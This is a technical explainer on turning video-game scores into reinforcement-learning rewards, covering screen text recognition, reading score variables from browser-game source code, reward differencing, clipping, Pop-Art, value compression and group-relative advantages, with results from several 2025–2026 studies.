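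The program converts each checkpoint into a percentage of the game based on when it appears in the walkthrough. Reaching the first warp star or mini-boss in Kirby's Dream Land counts as 4.81 per cent, and reaching the second stage counts as 13.82 per cent. The best models tested in 2025 reached that first checkpoint but none in the other nine games, so they averaged 0.48 per cent across all ten. Zhang and colleagues had to grade the runs by hand to distinguish models that had made some progress from those that had made none.

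They used the checkpoints only for evaluation and gave the models no reward during play. There were so few checkpoints that nearly every attempt would have earned zero if they had served as a training reward. The method also requires unavoidable stages that look the same however the player reaches them, so it can't be used in much of an open world.

### Recognising text instead of digits

On-screen messages can show that an agent has completed a task even if the game has no score. Google DeepMind used them to test SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D games. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds (2024)* describes tasks such as "mine carbon" in No Man's Sky and "collect wood" in Valheim, two games that display a lot of text. A program looks for the relevant words on the screen and sometimes also checks which keys the agent pressed.

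These checks use few resources and don't depend on a human judge's opinion, but they work only for events that the game reports in on-screen text. The game shows no message when an agent piles up rocks to mark a spot, for example. For such tasks, DeepMind asked experienced players to judge the recordings, and a vision-language model can now do some of this work. The first SIMA learned by imitating human players, so its training didn't use text recognition.

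*SIMA 2 (2025)* uses screen checks more widely than its predecessor, with checks written for eight commercial games and added tests of pixel colours. Where the task allows, the text must now stay on the screen for several seconds to count as success, and in some tasks the agent may perform only a few more actions after finishing. DeepMind wanted to favour agents that stop because they recognise that they have finished. The longer wait would also filter out words that the recogniser misread for a single frame.

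SIMA 2 learned partly by reinforcement learning, with a "verification function" to check whether it had completed each task. Its training games included commercial ones whose internal state DeepMind generally could not read, so some of those functions probably relied on the screen, though the paper doesn't confirm this.

*ScreenExplorer (2025)* trains a vision-language model to explore computer interfaces and uses recognised text in the reward. Before each action, the model states what it intends to do. The environment recognises the text where the model acts and rewards the model if that text is close in meaning to the stated intention. It also rewards changes on the screen, but gives no reward if the model's output has the wrong format. A misread letter probably weakens one match slightly, while a misread digit in a score can add thousands of points.

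No well-known system from 2025 or 2026 seems to still train on score digits recognised from the screen, though less visible or private projects may. Recent work tends to get the score from inside the game. Qiu and colleagues read it from a variable in the source code, and *What Makes a Good Move? (2026)* takes it from the environment's state, then values each move by the average gain in score over several continuations. Reading text from the screen can still be difficult, even with better general-purpose recognition. *The Bootstrap Paradox of Game Automation* (jnesss, 2025) describes a hobby program that plays through a mobile game's tutorial from one screenshot per second. It involved no reinforcement learning, but its developer still ended up building a custom text recogniser.

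## Finding the score in a game's source code

A developer who has a game's source code can look up the variable that holds the score instead of searching memory for it or recognising its digits on the screen. Doing this by hand for thousands of games would take a long time. Qiu and colleagues used a coding agent, a language model that can search and analyse files of code. They obtained programs that read the score in 395 small browser games, then used the scores to train a model to play.

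### One variable and one line

Suppose the code for Snake contains these lines:

```javascript
let p = 0;
let best = Number(localStorage.snakeBest) || 0;

function eat()     { p += 1; grow(); placeApple(); }
function crash()   { if (p > best) localStorage.snakeBest = best = p; over = true; }
function restart() { p = 0; over = false; }
```

The variable `p` holds the score. It starts at 0, rises by one with each apple and returns to 0 when the player restarts. `best` holds the high score, which the browser stores between visits. Neither variable is named `score`, but reading a few lines of code is enough to tell them apart. On a console, telling a score from a high score can require writing new values into memory and watching the screen.

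To let the host read the score, the developer adds one line:

```javascript
window.__RL_GET_SCORE__ = () => p;
```

All scripts on a web page share the `window` object, so the host can find the reader there. The right-hand side is a function that returns the current value of `p` each time the host calls it. Without the `() =>`, the line would copy the value once, and the host would always read 0.

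Many browser games wrap their code in a function, which hides the variables from the rest of the page, so the line that exposes the score must go inside that function. A game may also create a new object for each attempt and keep the score in it. The code that reads the score must then look up the current object every time, or it will keep returning the score from the first attempt.

For each game, Qiu and colleagues' agent reports the objective, the controls, how play starts and ends, which variable holds the score, and where code to read that variable could be inserted. It must also cite the code that initialises and updates the score. This helps expose bad guesses, because an agent that picks an unused variable named `score` will find no update to cite.

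A benchmark needs more information from each game than a single score. In *GameWorld*, Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026) selected 233 variables by hand across 34 browser games, an average of almost seven per game. These include lives, coins and checkpoints, which their tests use to check particular tasks.

Games from the js13kGames competition are unusually well suited to automated reading. The rules (js13kGames, 2021) limit each game to 13,312 bytes when zipped, including pictures and sound. Entrants must also publish a readable version of the code with descriptive variable names and comments, and most games may not load libraries or data from elsewhere. *Intro to js13kGames* (Mazur, 2025) put the archive at about 2,500 games. Qiu and colleagues started with 2,522, so they probably covered most of the archive at the time. The archive is still growing, and Enclave Games (2026), the organiser's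 studio, reported a record 317 entries for the 2026 competition.

### Six conditions for a usable score

A game's score can make a poor reward, so Qiu and colleagues set six conditions. Each is shown here with an invented game that fails it.

| Condition | Game that fails | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| The game itself maintains the number | A platform game has no score, so the coding agent proposes the hero's distance from the start | The agent would be inventing a reward |
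| It rises with performance | Minigolf counts strokes | Worse play would earn more reward |
| It changes often | A puzzle game awards one point per level, and each level takes ten minutes | Almost every short episode would earn 0 |
| It depends on the player | A dice game adds the number rolled, whichever key the player presses | No action is better than another |
| It does not grow passively | A bakery game pays one coin per second, even if nobody touches the keys | Waiting would earn reward |
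| It is suitable for differencing | A shooter lets the player spend points on better weapons | A good purchase would look like a loss |

Besides made-up measures, the first condition set by Qiu and colleagues excludes expressions that the agent has to construct and sums that cover only part of the score. Suppose a game stores points for coins and points for enemies in separate variables and adds them only when it draws the total. The total on the screen would be a good score, but the game doesn't store it, and either variable alone would be incomplete. Rejecting such games loses some usable rewards, but the agent never has to decide how much a coin is worth compared with an enemy.

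It can be hard to tell whether a score grows passively or reflects skill. In many endless runners, the score counts distance and rises without any key presses until the character hits an obstacle. Avoiding obstacles takes skill, so the score still distinguishes good play from bad. Qiu and colleagues list dinosaur runners among the game families in their training set, so at least some runners were not excluded. Those games may award points for each obstacle cleared instead of for distance.

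None of the six conditions excludes points that a player can collect repeatedly without advancing in the game. For example, a shooter with an endless supply of weak enemies at the entrance could meet all six.

### From 2,522 games to 395

The coding agent's analysis of the 2,522 games had five possible outcomes:

| Outcome of the source analysis | Games | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Score judged eligible | 853 | 34% |
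| Score rejected | 290 | 11% |
| No score found | 923 | 37% |
| Uncertain | 167 | 7% |
| Analysis failed | 289 | 11% |

The last two rows reflect the agent's limits more than the games themselves. Together they cover 456 entries, nearly a fifth of the collection, and some of those may have had usable scores.

A program then applied a strict filter. A game passed only if the agent had high confidence in a score that met the conditions and the game could run by itself. The program rejected games with missing files and games that needed resources from other sites, a server, or input from a camera or microphone. Some entries were bound to fail, because the competition has a category for multiplayer games that run on a server. The filter passed 395 games, about 16 per cent of the original collection and less than half of the 853 with eligible scores. It rejected 1,667 and marked the other 460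 for review, for example because they used a gamepad or a virtual-reality headset. The 16 per cent figure depends partly on how strict the filter was. Only games that passed were used in training, so having a person check the 460 might have enlarged the collection considerably.

The agent judged the reward conditions by reading the code and did not test them in play. Reading can miss what happens when parts of a program interact. For example, a game might give the hero a shield and award ten points whenever an enemy touches it. If enemies always run towards the hero, the score rises even when the player does nothing, although the code that adds the points looks like a reward for fighting. Running the game for a minute without pressing any keys would reveal the problem.

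*Octax* (2025) describes a method that combines code analysis with observation of play for games on CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s. The method first looks for the instruction that splits a number into decimal digits, which often means the game is about to display that number. It then monitors memory while a person plays to see which values change when the player scores. Values that rise are probably scores, and values that fall are probably lives or health. This is slower because somebody has to play every game, but it can catch a variable that looks right in the code yet never changes. Similarly, Jiang and colleagues had other agents play the tasks in their collection, because a coding agent's own tests can pass even if the progress measure never updates.

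### Learning from the screen, without an end signal

The source code and the score reader stay with the host, so the model in training plays from the screen. At each request it sees up to seven frames from the last 18 seconds, including any score the game displays. It isn't told the rules or controls. For every game, it gets the same general instruction to work out the game from the pictures, start it, make progress and recover after failure.

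The host doesn't click through the menus either, so the model has to start each of the 395 games itself. If it never finds the start button, it will probably earn no reward for that episode. Leaving this step to the model makes training less efficient, but it gives the model practice at starting unfamiliar games. Gym Retro, by contrast, began every episode at a saved point where play could start immediately.

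Detecting the end of an episode is harder to automate than reading a score, even though the coding agent reported how each game ends. One game might set a variable such as `over`, another might return to the title screen, and a third might restart the level immediately. A score that drops to 0 doesn't prove that the game has ended, because the player may have lost points to a penalty.

Because they had no reliable signal, Qiu and colleagues limited every episode to 32 requests to the model or 192 seconds of game time, whichever ran out first. If the snake crashes after ten seconds, the model has to recognize this from the screen and restart the game, and the limits do not reset. If it fails to do so, it may spend the remaining time on the game-over message. Crashing is still a disadvantage because the model loses time in which it could have scored more points.

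If developers have a language model write new games to a specification, they don't have to search for the score or guess when a game has ended. *PlayTrain* (2026) requires each game to provide a score that starts at 0 and rises when the player does something good, so the host can compute the reward from changes in the score. Each game must also report a win or a loss. According to the instructions, a random player should score almost nothing and a skilled player should score a lot. A generated game can still break these rules, but its developers know where the score should be and how it should behave.

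### What the scores added to training

Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B, a vision-language model with about two billion parameters, in two stages. In the first, it learned to imitate 31,626 replies from a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, which had played the 395 games. Each reply contained the larger model's reasoning and a list of actions. Qiu and colleagues kept correctly formatted replies whether or not they earned points, so this stage did not use the extracted scores. In the second stage, the small model played the same games itself and received rewards based on changes in score.

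They then tested the model on Ouyang and colleagues' benchmark, which contains none of the training programs. The benchmark measures progress as how far a run has moved from the starting value towards the task's target, so 150 points towards a target of 600 would count as 25 per cent. The test used one task, usually a demanding one, from each of 31 games, with four three-minute runs per task. Unlike in training, the model received instructions for each game, and the game kept running while the model computed its reply.

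Mean progress was 5.08 per cent for the original model, 17.68 per cent after imitation and 21.82 per cent after reinforcement learning. The last column of the table shows each category's contribution to the gain from reinforcement learning, which is the change in the category's average multiplied by the category's share of the 31 tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Original model | After imitation | After reinforcement learning | Contribution to last gain |
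|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arcade | 7 | 2.21% | 15.95% | 13.21% | −0.62 points |
| Platformer | 7 | 1.14% | 20.69% | 21.38% | +0.16 |
| Puzzle | 6 | 5.48% | 14.67% | 24.13% | +1.83 |
| Runner | 8 | 12.63% | 24.56% | 26.26% | +0.44 |
| Simulation | 3 | 0.00% | 2.34% | 26.45% | +2.33 |
| All | 31 | 5.08% | 17.68% | 21.82% | +4.14 |

Much of the first improvement came from learning to reply in the right format. The model had to list its actions for the next three seconds, and the share of valid replies rose from 0.64 per cent in the original model to 97.86 per cent after imitation. The original model reached 13.83 per cent on the same tasks with the benchmark's own, simpler interface, so its score of 5.08 per cent understates how well it could already play.

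Only the last 4.14 points came from training on the scores. The share of valid replies barely changed in that stage, so Qiu and colleagues attribute the gain to better choices of action. The trained model matched its much larger teacher, which achieved 21.83 per cent with the same three-second action lists. With six-second lists, the teacher achieved 26.46 per cent.

About 56 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning came from three simulation tasks, in the games Fireboy and Watergirl (two characters who must cooperate), Monkey Mart (running a shop) and Wolfenstein 3D (a shooter). On each of these tasks, at least one of the four runs made no progress, while the best runs averaged 50.26 per cent progress. On the other 28 tasks, mean progress rose only from about 19.3 to 21.3 per cent. Across all 31 tasks, the number of runs that reached their target rose from six to nine out of 124.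 These results are encouraging for rewards found by an automated search, but a few lucky runs could account for a good part of the gain.

In the same study, the larger model also wrote programs to play the games and revised them using screenshots and records of earlier attempts. This method needed no score reader and reached 32.30 per cent on these 31 tasks. The comparison favours the programs, since a larger model wrote them and the result counts the best of up to eight one-minute attempts. Still, extracting scores from hundreds of games was not the only way to improve play on new games, and it was not clearly the best way.

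Some of the test games also resemble the training games, although they are separate programs. Both collections include dinosaur runners and versions of Snake, Tetris, Breakout and Flappy Bird, and all five types appear in the 31 tasks. Part of the test therefore measures whether the model can play a new version of a game it has practised.

This overlap doesn't obviously explain the gain from reinforcement learning. Snake and Breakout are in the arcade category, where progress fell, and Flappy Bird and the dinosaur runner are in a category where it rose by less than two points. None of the three simulation games is in the five families. Tetris may be an exception, since the trained model reached 51.29 per cent on it, while its teacher with three-second lists reached 46.33 per cent. The overlap may have helped more during imitation, when the small model could copy how its teacher played these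 familiar games.

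## Turning a running score into a training reward

A score reader outputs a series of numbers, such as 0, 10, 10 and 60, but the training algorithm needs a reward for each action. If the reward at each step were the current score, the agent would be rewarded repeatedly for the same points. An agent that scored 100 points and then stood still for 1,000 steps would receive 100,000 in reward for those steps. Differencing uses the change in score since the previous step as the reward, so each point counts once. *Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2016) called it standard in Atari research.

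### Why the changes add up to the score

Write $s_t$ for the score just before action *t*, so that the reward for the action is $r_t = s_{t+1} - s_t$. Over an episode of *T* actions, the rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} (s_{t+1} - s_t) = s_T - s_0$$

because every score between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. In the example above, the rewards are 10, 0 and 50, and their sum is 60. An agent that maximises the undiscounted return therefore maximises its final score, and it doesn't matter when the points arrive. (Potential-based shaping, a way of adding extra rewards to guide an agent, relies on a similar cancellation.)

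With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the intermediate scores no longer cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (s_{t+1} - s_t) = \gamma^{T-1} s_T - s_0 + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} s_t$$

The last term is a weighted sum of the scores along the way, so the agent benefits from getting points early. Suppose it can have 100 points now or 150 points 50 steps later. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the later points are worth about 91, so the agent should take the 100, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ they are worth about 143, so it should wait. *Observe and Look Further* (Pohlen, Piot and colleagues, 2018) used 0.999 on Atari games to extend the agent's planning horizon roughly tenfold, but had to add a term to the training objective to keep learning stable.

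### Resets, menus and bonus screens

When each reward is the change in score, the rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, so a reset partway through an episode cancels the points earned before it. Suppose an agent scores 1,250, dies, restarts at 0 and reaches 300 before the time limit. It has earned 1,550 points, but its rewards add up to 300. It would have kept all 1,250 by staying on the game-over screen, so training could teach it never to restart. The host can prevent this by ending the episode when the game ends. If it lets play continue, it has to detect the reset and take 0 as the new starting score.

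A menu that reuses the score's memory address has the same effect as a misread digit, except that the agent can cause it at will. Suppose the score is 1,250 and the address holds 7,000 while the menu is open. Opening the menu gives a reward of 5,750. If the agent closes it ten steps later, the matching penalty is only about 5,200 after discounting at $\gamma = 0.99$, so the agent gains about 550 in discounted reward without scoring any points.

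After a level, many games show a separate screen that adds a bonus for remaining time or lives. If the episode ends before this screen, the agent never receives the bonus and has less reason to hurry. If the episode continues, the agent receives the points while its actions have no effect, and the training algorithm has to credit those points to actions taken many steps earlier.

### Why games cannot share raw scores

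The highest possible Atari scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). A point in one game is therefore hardly comparable to a point in another, and the difference in scale also interferes with learning.

Many agents use a neural network to predict the return. After each prediction, the training algorithm computes a target from the rewards that followed and adjusts the network in proportion to the error, so larger scores lead to larger adjustments. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez et al., 2016) showed that this effect is quadratic in the network's lower layers, because both the error and the weights above those layers grow with the targets. Multiplying all scores by 100 therefore makes the adjustments to those layers 10,000 times larger.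 A learning rate that suits Surround would be far too high for Video Pinball, where scores are much larger. If one network learned both games, Video Pinball would dominate its training.

### Clipping to −1, 0 and +1

The simplest remedy is clipping, which keeps only the sign of each reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih and colleagues (2013) clipped rewards so they could use the same network design and learning rate for seven Atari games. They warned that clipping could hurt performance because the agent could no longer tell a large reward from a small one.

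In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet is worth 10 points, a power pellet 50, and the four ghosts that the player can eat after a power pellet 200, 400, 800 and 1,600. A power pellet and four ghosts are worth 3,050 points, but only 5 after clipping. Twelve ordinary pellets are worth 120 points, or 12 after clipping. Ignoring discounting, an agent trained on clipped rewards would take the pellets if it had to choose, and give up more than 2,900 points. Van Hasselt and colleagues note that clipping makes the agent optimise the frequency of rewards instead of their sum.

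Clipping also makes the reward depend on how the game updates its score. Arkanoid adds a 150-point award in six instalments, so an agent that acts between them receives six clipped rewards. An agent receives only one clipped reward when a game adds 1,000 points at once.

Even so, clipping works well on Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) explains that collecting many rewards, whatever their size, suits the design of many Atari games, and in its comparison clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives. Some research still uses clipping, including *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026). Clipping fails when the sizes of rewards show the agent what matters, as they do in Pitfall and Skiing according to *First return, then explore* (2020). That paper instead multiplies all of a game's rewards by one constant, chosen from earlier successful play so that returns are about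 the same size in every game. A ghost worth 1,600 points therefore remains 160 times as valuable as a pellet. This method requires that a person or an earlier agent has already played the game well enough to show what size of return to expect.

### Pop-Art

Pop-Art, introduced by van Hasselt and colleagues, adjusts the scale during training and so needs no earlier play. It leaves the rewards alone and normalises the targets from which the network learns to predict returns. For a target $Y$, the network learns

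$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $\mu$ is a running average of the targets and $\sigma$ measures their spread. After each new target, the algorithm updates both:

$$\mu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\mu + \beta Y, \qquad \nu \leftarrow (1-\beta)\nu + \beta Y^2, \qquad \sigma^2 = \nu - \mu^2$$

The step size $\beta$ determines how quickly old targets lose influence. The algorithm updates the scale before it trains on the new target, which limits the error even the first time a very large score appears. With $\beta = 10^{-4}$, the normalised target always lies between −100 and 100.

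Changing the scale creates another problem. Suppose $\mu = 100$ and $\sigma = 50$, and the network outputs 0.4 for some position. The predicted return is $0.4 \times 50 + 100 = 120$. If better play raises $\mu$ to 200 and $\sigma$ to 100, the same output would suddenly mean 240, although nothing about the position has changed. Pop-Art therefore corrects the weights *w* and the constant *b* in the network's last layer at the same moment:

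$$w_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}\,w, \qquad b_{\text{new}} = \frac{\sigma b + \mu - \mu_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{new}}}$$

The network now outputs −0.8, and the prediction is still $-0.8 \times 100 + 200 = 120$. This step gives the method its name, which stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets".

*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) tested Pop-Art where scale matters most, with a single agent learning 57 Atari games. Scores were normalised so that random play was 0 per cent and a human reference player was 100. With clipped rewards, the median score across the games was 110 per cent with Pop-Art and barely 60 per cent without it. With raw scores, the agent using Pop-Art still reached 101 per cent, while the one without it stayed close to zero. Another comparison agent predicted returns separately for each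 game but used no rescaling, and its results confirmed that the gain came from the rescaling.

Pop-Art may not help when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards of Catch, a simple game, by 0.001, 1 and 1,000, and trained a standard agent 12 times at each scale. At 1,000, the agent scored 0.002 without Pop-Art and 0.996 with it. At 0.001, both versions did little better than chance. At the original scale, the agent scored slightly lower with Pop-Art (0.975) than without it (0.993). Catch is a very small test, but the results suggest that developers should still check for games whose rewards are tiny fractions.

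### Compressing large values

Pohlen and colleagues took a different approach and compressed the predicted returns. *Apex DQfQ*, an explanatory note on their work, gives the function as

$$h(z) = \operatorname{sign}(z)\left(\sqrt{|z|+1} - 1\right) + \varepsilon z, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-2}$$

For large scores, the square root does most of the compressing at first. The small term $\varepsilon z$ keeps the function from becoming too flat, and it takes over once values reach the tens of thousands. The network learns a compressed value $Q$ for each action. To compute a new target, the algorithm expands the best value of the next position with the inverse function $h^{-1}$, adds the reward in real points, and compresses the result:

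$$\text{target} = h\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} h^{-1}\big(Q(x', a')\big)\right)$$

Here $x'$ is the next position and $a'$ ranges over the actions available there. Adding the points before compressing them keeps ten rewards of 10 equal to one reward of 100, apart from discounting. The table shows how the main methods treat a single pellet and the most valuable ghost.

| Method | Pellet | Ghost | Ghost ÷ pellet |
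|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 10 | 1,600 | 160 |
| Clipping | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One multiplier per game (here 0.01) | 0.1 | 16 | 160 |
| Compression with *h* | 2.4 | 55.0 | 23 |

Compression can change the agent's choice when luck is involved, though it never reverses the order of two certain outcomes. Suppose the agent can have 500 points for certain or an even chance of 1,100 points or nothing. The gamble is worth 550 points on average. After compression, the certain option is worth 26.4 and the gamble is worth half of 43.2, or 21.6, so the agent would choose the 500.

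Pohlen and colleagues' agent beat the average human on 40 of 42 Atari games, using the same settings for every game. It also learned from human demonstrations, so we can't tell from this result how much compression contributed. Later work provides better evidence. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that compression performed significantly better than Pop-Art and became the dominant way to handle unclipped Atari rewards, including in Agent57, then the state-of-the-art Atari agent.

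### Comparing episodes of the same game

Qiu and colleagues needed one reward rule for all 395 of their browser games. They had the model play each game several times and compared the attempts, without using clipping or a network that predicts returns.

Their model plans ahead, so the host first has to match points to decisions. Each reply adds actions to a queue, usually three seconds' worth, and those actions start only after the earlier ones have finished. The host records which reply produced each action. The reward for a reply is the change in score while its own actions ran. Points that arrive while the model is still writing a reply go to the earlier reply whose actions earned them.

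The return $G_{e,j}$ of reply *j* in episode *e* is the undiscounted sum of its reward and the rewards of the replies after it. For each update, the training program draws four games and plays eight episodes of each. It then computes the advantage, which says how much better a reply did than a baseline:

$$A_{e,j} = \frac{G_{e,j} - \bar{G}_{-e,j}}{\sigma}$$

$\bar{G}_{-e,j}$ is the average return from reply *j* onwards in the other episodes of the same game, and $\sigma$ is a measure of spread that all replies in the game's group share. The example below uses four episodes of Snake, covers only the tenth reply, and computes $\sigma$ from these four returns alone.

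| Episode | Return from tenth reply | Average of the others | Difference | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2.00 | +4.00 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 3.33 | −1.33 | −0.45 |
| C | 4 | 2.67 | +1.33 | +0.45 |
| D | 0 | 4.00 | −4.00 | −1.34 |

If this version of Snake gave 1,000 points per apple, every number would be 1,000 times larger except the advantages in the last column, which would stay the same. Snake could therefore share a training run with any other game. Within a game, large awards still count for more than small ones.

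The comparison is rough because the episodes can be in quite different situations by the tenth reply. Episode A may be in the middle of a good run while episode D is still on the title screen, and A's tenth reply then gets credit for a favourable position that earlier replies created. Qiu and colleagues first tried giving every reply in an episode the same advantage, based on the whole episode. They saw no clear improvement, probably because this method credited the bad replies in a good episode as much as the good ones.

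### What happens to lost points

Qiu and colleagues excluded a reply from training whenever the score fell during it. Their score reader could not distinguish a penalty from a hidden reset, and treating a reset from 1,250 to 0 as a penalty would have punished the model for starting a new game. They also excluded replies with unreliable score readings, replies that spanned a known reset and replies whose actions ran only in part. They kept replies that left the score unchanged.

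An excluded reply also splits the episode in two, because returns sum rewards only up to the split. The table shows an episode with five replies.

| Reply | Change in score | Return with plain differencing | Return with losses masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +10 | 40 | 20 |
| 2 | +10 | 30 | 10 |
| 3 | −30 | 20 | excluded |
| 4 | +10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | +40 | 40 | 40 |

If the score fell after the third reply because the game reset, the last column makes sense, since the later points belong to a new game. If the fall was a penalty, the reply that caused it is not directly penalized, and a loss of 3,000 points would give the same column. The loss lowers rewards only indirectly, because earlier replies get no credit for points earned after it.

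Masking score drops could teach a model to gamble. If a game let players stake their points, training would include the winning bets and leave out the losing ones, so even a terrible bet would look profitable. Such games are probably rare in this collection because Qiu and colleagues selected scores that suited differencing. A penalty can also be hidden within a successful reply, since a reply that earns 50 points and loses 30 counts as +20. Masking is a reasonable choice when resets are common and penalties are rare. A developer with a reliable reset signal could keep the penalties.

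### When the best of eight is still bad

Ranking attempts against each other also has a weakness that better score reading can't fix, which is that the best attempt can still be terrible. Qiu and colleagues encountered this when they trained their model further on Stack, a game in which the player drops moving blocks onto a tower. The game cuts off whatever hangs over the edge, and the next block is only as large as what remains, so small errors compound. The goal is 30 layers, and a player who keeps 95 per cent of the block 30 times ends with about 21.5 per cent of the original area.

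OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran most of this experiment, including building a simulator of the game. In each of 128 updates, the model wrote eight replies to the same situation, and the simulator tried each one on its own copy of the tower. That made 1,024 candidate moves. If *q* is the fraction of the block that survives, a drop that landed earned

$$0.2 + 0.8q^4$$

while misses and missed opportunities brought penalties. The training program then normalised the rewards within each group of eight.

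An audit of all 1,024 candidates found 115 drops that kept less than half the block but still received a positive advantage. One kept 0.89 per cent of the block and received +1.59. Its reward before normalisation was almost exactly 0.2, the minimum for landing at all. Suppose two of the eight replies in a group land and receive 0.2, while the other six miss and receive the same penalty. After the program subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation, the two landings have an advantage of about +1.73, whatever the size of the penalty. The advantages rank landing above missing but carry no information that both outcomes are bad.

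The 0.89 per cent drop was worse than doing nothing. When a hand-written program took over after the drop, the tower ended at two layers, whereas the same program completed all 30 if the model had waited instead.

For a second run from the same starting model, Astra made the reward stricter. A drop now earned a positive reward only if

$$q \geq \max(0.90,\; q_{\text{ref}} - 0.01)$$

where $q_{\text{ref}}$ is the fraction that the hand-written program's move would have kept. The training program used this reward directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean, so a poor drop could no longer profit from seven worse ones. Rescored under this rule, all 115 moves became negative.

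Across eight test games in the simulator, the starting model averaged 3.50 layers out of 30. The model trained with relative comparison averaged 3.75, and the one trained with the stricter reward averaged 4.00. Each increase is a total of two layers over all eight games, so it could easily be luck. In the original game, the stricter version averaged 3.25 layers over four games, against 2.25 for its starting model.

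The audit leaves little doubt that relative comparison rewarded bad moves, but correcting this hardly improved play. After training, the model's drops kept only about 55 per cent of the block on average, up from 49. One likely reason for the small gain is that the model rarely produced a good move to learn from, since only 76 of the 1,024 candidates in the second run were precise enough to earn a positive reward.

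### Trying every move from the same position

*What Makes a Good Move?* also compares moves from the same position but tests every available move instead of eight samples. Its method, LightAct, first collects up to 1,024 different positions from one game. For each position, it restores the saved game, makes one of the possible moves and lets an untrained copy of the model continue, for ten decisions in total. It repeats this four times per move and averages the gain in score:

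$$\hat{Q}(a) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=1}^{4}\left(s_{\text{end}}^{(k)} - s_{\text{start}}\right)$$

Averaging the points gained over continuations of the game captures a move's later effects, which the immediate change in score leaves out. In one position in 2048, a puzzle in which players slide and merge numbered tiles, moving left and moving right both earn 24 points immediately. After ten decisions, the average gain is 144 points for moving right and 67 for moving left, because the board after moving right offers better merges.

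LightAct then rescales the averages so that the best move in each position earns 1 and the worst earns 0:

$$r(a) = \frac{\hat{Q}(a) - \hat{Q}_{\min}}{\hat{Q}_{\max} - \hat{Q}_{\min}}$$

Moving right gets 1.000 and moving left gets 0.330. If all moves have the same average, they all get 0. Otherwise, the best move gets 1, even in a hopeless position. If the estimates are right, that move is the best one available here, whereas in Stack a better option could be missing from the eight samples.

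Averaging only four continuations gives noisy estimates, though, and the rescaling can magnify the noise. If the lowest average is 100 and the highest is 101, those moves get rewards of 0 and 1, just as they would if the averages were 10 and 500. The estimates also depend on how well the untrained model plays the continuations. A move that sets up a clever combination gets no credit for it if the model never plays the combination.

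The researchers trained three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model only on positions from the game 2048, then tested them on all 170 tasks in the GameWorld benchmark. The benchmark paused each game while the models chose their moves.

| Model size | Progress before | Progress after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 13.3% | 36.9% | 3.7% | 13.9% |
| 4 billion | 11.3% | 40.5% | 3.5% | 17.6% |
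| 9 billion | 28.8% | 41.8% | 10.0% | 18.4% |

Progress rose in all five categories of game, and the gains persisted with two other training algorithms. Positions from Tetris also produced gains in every category for the smallest model. The best result is close to Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 41.9 per cent but far below a novice human's 64.1 per cent.

Learning which moves are good in 2048 seems unlikely to explain so much of this improvement. The middle model's progress in running games rose from 8.2 to 49.7 per cent, and sliding tiles has little in common with jumping over obstacles. Replies with an invalid format earned 0 during training, and repeating a move that changed nothing usually scored badly, so the models may have learned mainly to use the right format and to try something else when stuck. They might have learned these useful habits from a simpler reward too. The published comparisons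 vary the source game, the training algorithm and the way of collecting positions, but none isolates the effect of these habits.

Besides a score reader, the method also needs a host that can save and restore the complete game, and a game with a short list of possible moves. With four possible moves, 1,024 positions require up to about 147,000 decisions by the model before training begins. Points that arrive more than ten decisions later don't count.

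### Comparing scores with human play

Rescaling within a group or position is enough for training, but it can't show whether 5,000 points in a game is a good result. For that, a developer needs an outside reference. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GameStore*, used people. They generated 100 small games based on popular titles from the Apple App Store and Steam and had 106 participants play ten games each, for two minutes per game. They then set the median human score in each game to 100:

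$$\text{normalised score} = \operatorname{clip}\left(100 \times \frac{\text{raw score}}{\text{human median}},\; 1,\; 10{,}000\right)$$

The clip function raises values below 1 to 1 and lowers values above 10,000 to 10,000. Unlike the Atari measure, this formula doesn't subtract a random player's score, so it overstates a model's skill in games where random key presses earn points.

Ying and colleagues combined the game scores using the geometric mean, which multiplies *n* results and takes the *n*th root. On a scale where 100 is human level, a model that scores 10 in one game and 1,000 in another has an ordinary average of 505, about five times human level, but a geometric mean of 100. The geometric mean therefore keeps one unusually high score from hiding failure in the other games.

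A single zero would make the whole geometric mean zero, so the formula needs a lower limit on each game's score. The best of seven models scored 8.5. All the models got almost nothing in 30 to 40 per cent of the games and typically reached 10 to 30 per cent of the human median in most of the others. Suppose a model is at a lower limit of 1 in 35 games and scores 25 in the remaining 65. Its geometric mean is 8.1, but with a lower limit of 0.1 the same play would give 3.6. Because the mean depends so heavily on the lower limit, the share of games in which a model fails completely is worth reporting alongside it.

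Those results are also out of date. *VISTA* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied the same normalisation to the ten games that Ying and colleagues had made public. GPT-5.6 Sol scored above the human median when equipped with software that let it look back at any earlier frame. Han and colleagues caution that the public games may have been in the model's training data.

The median human score on a game could also set the scale of its training reward, since dividing by the median applies one multiplier per game. Collecting human scores takes a modest amount of time for a small collection. Ying and colleagues' participants played for about 35 hours in total, which gave each game ten or eleven human scores. At the same rate, the 395 browser games would take about 140 hours, and every game added later would need its own human scores.

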